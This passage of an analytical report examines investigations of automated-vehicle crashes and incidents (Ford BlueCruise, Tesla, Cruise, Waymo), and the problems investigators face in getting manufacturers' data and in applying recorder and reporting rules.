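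The first of these items covers three recommendations, and the third covers two. Both recommendations to Ford apply to new vehicles, so they would not change existing cars like the two that crashed. The Board also repeated an earlier call for all new vehicles to detect drunk drivers. Such detection would have addressed the main cause of the Philadelphia crash more directly than any change to BlueCruise.

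Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. That finding does not answer the Board's criticism of how Ford had designed the system to work.

BlueCruise shows that the Board was right about the weakness of steering-wheel torque as a measure of driver attention, but that replacing it with a camera is not enough, because the result depends on how the software judges the driver's glances. The crashes also show a limit of restricting systems by road type. Both happened on highways that Ford had approved, where the danger was a stopped car rather than cross traffic.

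### Spring, Texas: was anyone driving?

People can also blame automation for a crash in which it played no part. On 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential street in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both people inside. Police found nobody in the driver's seat. In remarks reprinted by The Dallas Express, Harris County constable Mark Herman said his preliminary investigation was determining that "there was no one at the wheel". The story spread quickly as a case of Autopilot driving by itself.

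The fire destroyed the car's main data storage. Investigators recovered the airbag control module, but it was also damaged, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The agency's laboratory repaired the event data recorder and extracted data from the last seconds before the crash, according to an NTSB statement quoted by Entrepreneur.

NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-Off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire, Spring, Texas* reports that the car accelerated from 39 mph to as much as 67 in the last five seconds and hit the tree at about 57. Throughout those five seconds, the accelerator pedal was between 8 and 98 percent down, nobody braked, and both occupants were wearing seat belts. In an update, NTSB (2021) reported that an impact had bent the steering wheel and that both front seats had been occupied.

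Investigators tested a similar car on the street to find out whether Autopilot could have been on. Fortune (2023) reported that Autopilot could not have worked there because Autosteer needs lane lines and the street had none. Adaptive cruise control could have worked, so the car might still have been holding its speed with nobody in the driver's seat. The pedal data ruled that out, because cruise control does not press the pedal. According to Shepardson and Jin, stored data also showed no use of Autopilot at any time while this owner had the car.

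The driver most likely survived the impact and climbed into the back to escape, which would explain the empty seat. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was excessive speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

Investigators could answer most of the question from five seconds of pedal, speed and seat-belt data on an ordinary recorder, because they did not need to know what any software had detected. The correction still took 22 months, and some reports then overcorrected in Tesla's favour. The Dallas Express wrote that the company had been "cleared of liability", but the NTSB does not decide liability.

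### Katy, Texas: an override with an unknown cause

The first reports also blamed automation for a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction where the road ended, crossed a lawn and hit a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that he had been using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026) reported that Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued the driver and Tesla within days.

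On 22 June, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), supported his account. It cited data from the car showing that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, then overridden it by pressing the pedal to 100 percent. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed.

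The data show that the software did not accelerate the car to 70 mph by itself. They also show that the driver's statement was incomplete rather than entirely false, since he had switched the system on. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* overstates the finding by saying that the acceleration "disabled" the system. The NTSB wrote only that he "overrode" it, and has not said whether the software was still steering as the car approached the junction.

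The data also don't show why he pressed the pedal. According to Engadget, he reportedly said that he had been changing the music and then passed out. If he was unconscious, investigators would need to ask whether the car's monitoring detected it, and whether a system that is supervising the road should allow full acceleration towards a house. If he mistook the accelerator for the brake, or pressed it deliberately, the cause would mostly be his own action. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) is a fair reading of the pedal data but not yet a finding about the cause.

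Prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter by 2 July, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). That was two weeks before the preliminary report. NHTSA has opened its own investigation of the crash. Tesla is a party to the NTSB's investigation, though it is unclear whether it had joined when Elluswamy published the pedal data. The NTSB does not appear to have released any further findings by early October 2026.

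## Cruise, 2023: an investigation commissioned by the company

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), hired its own investigators after the worst crash in its history. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She paused in the path of a Nissan, whose driver hit her without braking and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. It hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

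Cruise asked Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to explain what the car had done, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) published both reports on 25 January in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate robotaxis.

### Why the car moved again

Exponent finished its report in ten weeks. Its engineers inspected the car, interviewed Cruise staff and went through the recorded data frame by frame. Their timeline is about as precise as the NTSB's for the Tempe crash:

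| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Speed of the Cruise car (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She falls from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Cruise car hits her |
| +1.78 | 0 | Cruise car stops |
| +1.83 | 0 | It starts to move again |
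| +3.8 | – | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car |
| +5.8 | – | Software detects uneven wheel rotation and orders a stop |
| +8.8 | 0 | Cruise car stops for good |

The software had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path. The car therefore did not slow down, and it sped up slightly after the Nissan hit her.

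From then on the software tracked her only intermittently. Just before the Cruise car reached her, the lidar sensors used for collision detection had a view of only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software used the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit to work out which part of the car was involved in the collision. That position was wrong, so the software recorded a side impact.

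Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side impact like this one. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was trying to pull over, but the software did not accept its position as a place to stop because Cruise's map had the edge of the lane wrong. A side camera could see the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never tracked them.

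The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it could have continued for up to 100 feet to find a safe place to stop.

Misclassification mattered less here than at Tempe, because after a collision Cruise's software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. That makes it harder to defend a design that let the car drive on before anybody had checked whether someone had been hit. Exponent reviewed Cruise's justification for its pullover rules, but Cruise appears to have redacted the passage that follows.

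On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In a passage quoted by NHTSA, the company acknowledged that a car might pull over when it should stay still, including after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path.

### Could the Cruise car have stopped in time?

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car's collision with the woman "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, but this seems inconsistent with its own calculations. Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped short of her if the software had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before contact, which was also when she landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, and a computer can react in a fraction of a second. To use that time, the software would have had to anticipate that a collision in the next lane could obstruct the car's path. Exponent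 listed its failure to do so as a contributing factor.

Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for the driver to react and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, a total of at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. Like the NTSB's Tempe calculation, this comparison assumes the car kept its full speed while braking. A driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have begun braking 0.9 seconds before contact, just early enough to stop.

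Most drivers might well have been slower to react, or might not have realised that she could land in front of them, so Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is still reasonable. But a slower driver who braked before the impact would have hit her less hard, and Exponent did not calculate how much less. When Cruise released the findings, it went further than its consultants and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

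### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. The DMV accused Cruise of not disclosing that the car had moved again after the impact. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, then traced almost hour by hour who had known about the dragging.

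Cruise had early evidence that the car had moved a second time after the crash. A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and his photographs were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, an engineering director, posted a message about the second movement in a chat channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where it was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 and decided not to correct the company's public statement. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters until that afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman.

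Cruise briefed NHTSA by video call at 10:30 that morning. At a preparatory meeting, one of its lawyers had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play the full 45-second video and answer any questions, but not to point out the dragging. Wood played the video from home, but his internet connection kept failing. At least once he paused after the first impact to take questions and did not resume. Afterwards another Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Nobody at Cruise had told NHTSA this during the call, but the company sent the agency the full video at 1:40 p.m.

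Cruise took the same approach with the DMV an hour after the NHTSA call began. The DMV did not receive a copy of the full video for another ten days, and Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video it had seen. Officials asked about the dragging in only one of the day's briefings, the one in which the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport agencies.

The written reports are harder to excuse because a bad connection could not have affected them. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first report. In the second report, filed on 10 October, Cruise stated that there were no updates. By then Forbes had published a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise included the dragging only in its 30-day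 report, after consulting GM.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise was unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video while trying to hide the same facts from the DMV. That is a fair point about the video, but it doesn't explain why nobody mentioned the dragging when the video failed.

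### How the method compares with a safety board's

Cruise's approach had advantages. Exponent finished in ten weeks and Quinn Emanuel in three months, while the NTSB took 16 to 23 months for each of its three core cases. Quinn Emanuel could also read messages between Cruise's own lawyers, which a company would normally withhold from a safety board as privileged. Cruise later waived that privilege for about a month of its in-house lawyers' communications on the crash. The findings were also damaging to Cruise. Exponent traced the dragging to Cruise's software and map, and Quinn Emanuel held Cruise's leaders responsible for the loss of public trust. Many of Cruise's senior leaders left in December.

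But Cruise and GM set the scope of the investigation. Koopman (2024) points out that both reports excluded safety engineering and operational safety practices. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined Uber's safety culture and found most of the contributing factors in those areas. Neither report on Cruise explains who approved the rule that let a car move after hitting someone, or whether Cruise had tested what the car would do with a person underneath it. Quinn Emanuel recorded that engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and that Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. The firm left such decisions for people with technical expertise to judge, but Exponent had not been hired to judge them either.

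Exponent relied on Cruise for its information, much as the NTSB had relied on Uber, and wrote that it could not guarantee that the information was accurate or complete. But the NTSB can subpoena witnesses, whereas former Cruise contractors declined to speak to Quinn Emanuel or did not reply.

The redactions are a greater weakness. To protect business information, Cruise removed material from the published copy of Exponent's report, including the titles of seven of its nine tables and of two sections that apparently covered how the software interpreted the impact and what it did next. Outsiders can therefore read Exponent's explanation of the dragging but can't check much of the evidence for it. The NTSB has the power to publish such material when it needs it to support a key finding.

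No one outside the investigation had a formal right to challenge the drafts, as the parties to an NTSB investigation do. Police or another manufacturer's engineers might have spotted the problem in Exponent's braking calculation. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, although it was mainly investigating what Cruise had shown and told them.

Exponent's account of the second movement is credible because it goes against the client's interests and is consistent with the recall. Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent deserves more caution because Cruise needed that finding most.

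The NTSB could have investigated the crash but apparently did not, and it is unclear whether it considered doing so. The Board also investigates less serious crashes. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* includes a 2017 crash in Las Vegas in which nobody was hurt, involving a low-speed automated shuttle on its first day of testing with passengers.

### The penalties

The day after Cruise published the reports, Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Cruise then faced a possible state fine of $1.5 million and had offered to pay $75,000. In June 2024 it settled with the California Public Utilities Commission for $112,500.

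NHTSA imposed a much larger penalty, $1.5 million, in a consent order that September, because Cruise had left the dragging out of its first two written reports. The order supported Quinn Emanuel's account of those reports.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Quinn Emanuel had described the same omission only as a failure of supervision and of understanding the rules. A company may accept such an agreement to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove that any particular employee lied. But it shows that readers could not rely on the company-commissioned report alone to judge intent.

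All these penalties concerned Cruise's disclosures. The sums were small for a company backed by GM, and losing its California permit almost certainly cost Cruise far more.

### Austin: a wrong answer from a remote worker

In January 2026 the NTSB began investigating a case that did not involve a crash. Waymo's robotaxis had repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses that were displaying their stop signals in Austin, Texas. In November 2025 NHTSA had asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district had requested. The agency's email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), refers to 19 documented incidents.

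In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus, then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. All the affected cars had received a software update by the time Waymo filed the report.

The incident on 12 January 2026 therefore came after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car approaching a bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the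 bus, three of them before the Waymo car sent its prompt.

A remote assistant gives a driverless car information or advice but does not drive it. In this case the car acted correctly until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. A recall that changed only how the software recognises buses might not prevent that, so counting violations after the update can't establish whether the update failed. Investigators need to separate cases in which the car set off on its own from those in which a remote assistant told it to go.

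Investigators also need evidence from both ends of the connection. The NTSB will have to establish what images the worker saw, how clear and recent they were, and how long the worker had to answer. The prompt was ambiguous, since "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The worker's workload and training also matter, as does whether the car's software could have rejected an answer that conflicted with its own sensors. The preliminary report covers none of this. Investigators do have evidence from outside Waymo, because the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms.

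Cruise staff wrote in notes for the NHTSA briefing that the car pulled over because remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision. Exponent's timeline makes this very unlikely, because the car moved off 1.83 seconds after the impact, too soon for a person to have assessed the scene. One remote worker described seeing and hearing "the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. By the time Quinn Emanuel learned of these two workers, Cruise had carried out mass layoffs, and neither gave an interview. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not determine exactly what the remote team saw.

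After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica later that January, a remote assistant, also in Novi, called 911 and then directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

The school-bus violations continued. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB was investigating another illegal pass in Austin, on 25 March 2026. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the software fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to identify what caused the incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is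 weak evidence of improvement, partly because the schools were closed for the summer.

The NTSB has admitted Waymo and the Austin school district as parties, so the district, which reported the violations, can check the facts alongside the company that committed them. The case was still open in September 2026, and the NTSB does not appear to have published a docket or final report since. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

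## Who holds the data, and how investigators get it

In most crashes of automated vehicles, the only record of what the software did is in the vehicle or on the manufacturer's servers. After the Williston crash, the NTSB concluded that nobody can independently analyse or verify this record without the manufacturer's help. In Austin, however, investigators can check part of Waymo's account against the school bus's cameras.

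### Four kinds of dependence

Investigators have to obtain the data, decode them, find out what the car never recorded, and work out what the entries meant in the software. The NTSB needed Ford's help with all four tasks when it investigated the 2024 BlueCruise crashes.

Some of the data were on Ford's servers, because the cars regularly transmitted their speed, the status of BlueCruise and the driver's gaze. The rest were in modules in the wrecked cars. Ford had to get a tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system to read one type of module, and its technicians then decrypted the contents. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on.

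Ford also had to explain gaps in the data. In the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. It recorded that the software had requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but not whether the driver received one. Ford attributed the empty module in the San Antonio crash to a loss of power, which is doubtful because police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB never determined why the module was empty.

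Investigators also needed Ford's definitions to read the Philadelphia data correctly. For about a second, the module listed the vehicle ahead as "moving" although it had detected no vehicle, because "moving" was the default value. It then registered the stopped Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5.

### Asking, ordering and plugging in

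Ford supplied its data as a party to the investigation, as Uber did when it provided a playback of the Tempe crash. Investigators learn the most this way because they have access to the company's engineers as well as its data. However, the company largely decides what investigators find out about.

Even with a subpoena, investigators can get only records that exist. In the Mountain View case, the NTSB asked Tesla for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on. Tesla's lawyers replied that "we don't have any data analysis on user habits", and that the company relied on engineering experience, complaints and reviews of incidents. Tesla did have logs from which someone could have made such an analysis, and the NTSB thought NHTSA should have used them to find out how often drivers misused Autopilot.

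Investigators can use commercial tools to read crash data without the manufacturer's help, but only a narrow set of it. A carmaker that installs an event data recorder under Part 563 must make sure that a tool or method for reading it is commercially available. Pennsylvania's state police read the airbag module of the Ford in Philadelphia. Its data showed a speed of 71 to 72 mph, no braking or evasive steering, and an emergency braking system that was on but had not requested braking. Ford had recorded the emergency braking status voluntarily, but the module held no data about BlueCruise.

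### The Dutch decoding of Tesla's logs

In October 2021 the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, announced that it had decoded the driving data stored in Tesla cars. According to The Record, it reverse-engineered the logs rather than asking Tesla for the data. Industrial Distribution's *Government Lab Decrypts Tesla Driving Data* traces the work to a rear-end collision in which a Tesla on Autopilot had apparently been following another car too closely. Tesla gives data to owners and authorities on request, but Dutch officials said the company left out important details.

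The institute found far more data than investigators had known about. According to Cyprus Mail (2021), the cars stored data on Autopilot's operation, speed, accelerator position, steering angle and braking, in some cases for over a year. The institute also tested the log with a Model S and found the recorded speeds very accurate. Investigators of the Williston crash could make only a rough check of this kind.

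The decoded data helped explain a fatal Dutch crash. The National (2021) quotes Francis Hoogendijk, an investigator at the institute, as saying the driver had switched on only the adaptive cruise control and had not noticed that lane-keeping was off. The driver was distracted for too long, and the car crossed into the other lane. The log can show which system was on, but investigators still have to infer what the driver believed.

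The institute said it was the first research organisation to read and publish Tesla data beyond the event data recorder, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Dutch data extraction breakthrough could lead to better road crash investigations* (2021). The work reduces the first two kinds of dependence, and part of the third, since investigators who can read the whole log know what to ask for. It does much less for the fourth, because investigators still can't easily tell without Tesla's help why the software chose a particular steering angle. Tesla could also change the data format in a software update, and the institute would then have to decode it again.

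### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit in Florida showed that a manufacturer can also be wrong about what data it holds. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on through a junction in Key Largo at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. He hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

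The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had recovered data from damaged Teslas before. According to a press account quoted by FlowingData (2025), he opened a forensic copy of the car's Autopilot computer on a laptop and within minutes found key data that the computer had marked for deletion. Computers often leave such data in place until something else overwrites it. He also confirmed that Tesla had received a "collision snapshot" from the car moments after the crash.

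After the verdict, the Associated Press reported Tesla's explanation that it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data were there. The verdict does not settle whether that is true, because the jury was deciding who was responsible for the crash and what they owed. The answer makes little difference to an investigator, because a company's statement that it has no data is weak evidence that none exist, whether the company is concealing data or has overlooked them. The NTSB had to rely on such a statement at Williston.

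The plaintiffs' method would be hard to repeat in an ordinary investigation, because few police forces have all three of the plaintiffs' advantages: a forensic copy of the computer, a lawsuit that justified the expense and a specialist with rare skills.

Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, listed the case as pending in August. In its brief of 9 July, the Chamber objects to the size of the punitive award and to any legal duty to fit non-standard safety features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general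 of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. A ruling on those points might change what Tesla owes without affecting what the hacker found.

### Nine years of recommendations

After the Williston crash, the NTSB made three recommendations on data. It asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand a crash involving automation (H-17-37). It asked NHTSA to use that list as a benchmark for new vehicles and to make sure NTSB and NHTSA investigators could easily get the data (H-17-39). It also asked NHTSA to set a standard format and to require carmakers to report crashes, incidents and miles driven with automation on (H-17-40).

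NHTSA replied in February 2018 that voluntary compliance was best until the industry agreed on what to record. By February 2020 the Department of Transportation had not replied, although the law required a reply within 90 days. The NTSB repeated all three recommendations in its Mountain View report and classified the responses as unacceptable.

NHTSA changed its rule on event data recorders, but not in the way the NTSB wanted. In 2019 it dropped a proposal to make recorders compulsory, because 99.6 percent of new light vehicles in model year 2017 already had one that met Part 563. Its estimate for 2010 was 92 percent, which suggests the share was rising, although the NTSB had warned in 2017 that a growing share of cars lacked one. In December 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from two to ten times a second. It also planned to consider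 adding data on partial automation, but took that item off its agenda in 2025.

In March 2026 the NTSB closed the three old recommendations as unacceptable and superseded. In letters to NHTSA (NTSB, 2026), it replaced them with requests for automatic crash notification (H-26-2) and for automation data in Part 563 (H-26-3). NHTSA said it would review the recommendations, according to Shepardson.

The American rules and proposals differ from those abroad in what they would tell an investigator:

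| Rule or proposal | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Part 563, as amended in 2024 | 20 seconds of speed, braking and similar data | Whether automation was on |
| NTSB's proposed addition to Part 563 (H-26-3) | Whether systems were available and engaged, driver alerts, system faults | What the sensors detected, unless NHTSA adds it |
| European Union recorder rule, for all new cars since July 2024 | Activation of safety and accident-avoidance systems | What the sensors detected |
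| United Nations Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 lane-keeping | Times when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or failed | What the sensors detected; Level 2 systems |
| NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order | Reports of certain crashes with automation in use | Crashes the company never learns of; miles driven |

The longer recording under Part 563 would have covered the software's entire failure at Tempe, but it would have shown only a car travelling at a nearly constant speed. The recorder in the United Nations rule, called a data storage system for automated driving, is designed to establish whether the person or the system was driving, and does that well. The European recorder rule does not mention partial automation, but the NTSB argues that the rule covers it in effect, because carmakers must record adaptive cruise control and automatic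 steering. The NTSB says the record covers the 30 seconds before the event that triggers it.

H-26-3 could let police find out for themselves whether BlueCruise or Autopilot was on, although its wording does not say so. If automation data became part of Part 563, the existing requirement for a commercial reading tool would presumably apply to them. But a list of system faults would not explain a crash like the one in Philadelphia, where Ford's camera reported no blockage or other problem but did not identify the stopped cars as a threat. Investigators would need the entries on detection and confidence to explain that, and the proposal does not specifically require them.

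### What NHTSA's crash reports leave out

NHTSA's 2021 order requires companies to report what they know about crashes, but it does not require cars to record anything. For Level 2 systems, companies had to report a crash if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies originally had one day to report the first three kinds of crash after learning of them, and five days for the rest. An amendment in June 2025 gave them five days for all. NHTSA publishes most of the information.

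The reporting period starts only when the company learns of the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. Its cars did not transmit whether their airbags had inflated. Ford had submitted 35 reports by the end of 2025, of which at most two originated from data its cars transmitted.

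Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports by then, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other carmakers had each submitted fewer than ten. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its reported crashes from data its cars had transmitted, whereas many other companies depend on drivers to tell them, so the counts are not good evidence that Teslas crash far more often. More than half of the 2023 cars from nine other large manufacturers could both steer and control their speed, so such systems were common outside Tesla too. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

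The order therefore makes a company that collects little data look safer than one that collects a lot. Automatic notification would reduce this bias. A fair comparison would also need the number of miles driven with each system on, which the NTSB requested in 2017 but left out of its 2026 recommendations.

### Why manufacturers keep control

Tesla says it encrypts its driving data to keep its technology secret and to protect drivers' privacy. The NTSB accepted in 2017 that carmakers have a strong proprietary interest in their data, which they use to improve their systems. Carmakers also cite security, because attackers might also use any interface that gives investigators access to a car's computers.

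Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold the data that regulators have asked for. A record that Autopilot was on and had given two warnings reveals almost nothing about how it works. Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold records of what the software detected and how it classified objects, which investigators need most. The NTSB's existing rules on confidential material partly address that concern.

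Privacy is a good reason to keep a driver's records from strangers, but not from crash investigators. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives the car's owner or lessee ownership of the data in an event data recorder, but it lets federal investigators retrieve the data without consent if they do not disclose that person's identity. The act covers recorders as Part 563 defines them, so it does not clearly settle who owns a log like Tesla's. Privacy can hardly have been the obstacle in the Benavides case, since the people hurt in the crash were asking for the data.

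Security justifies controlling access to a vehicle's data, but the manufacturer need not be the only one able to read it. Investigators also want encryption, because it makes a log harder to alter. A carmaker could give investigators an authenticated tool that can read the data but not change it.

### Powers in the Netherlands and Britain

Like the NTSB, the Dutch Safety Board investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its legal powers are also broadly similar, and it can enter premises and demand information. Its 2019 study of automation in road traffic, *Who Is in Control?*, concluded that driver-assistance systems bring new risks as well as benefits. Tesla had cooperated with the Board, according to ETSC. The main difference is that the Netherlands has a state laboratory that has shown it can read a Tesla's log and can therefore check whether Tesla's answer to a request for information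 is complete.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, also without assigning blame. They can enter premises, seize evidence and require people to provide information. Even before any crash, a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle must share safety information with the regulator. Withholding it or giving false information can be a crime, in some cases for senior managers too. This duty comes closest to solving the problem of not knowing what to ask for, because the company must disclose important information without being asked.

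The British government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work. It covers only vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, so crashes like those at Williston, Mountain View or San Antonio, in which a driver was supposed to be supervising a Level 2 system, would fall outside the inspectors' remit.
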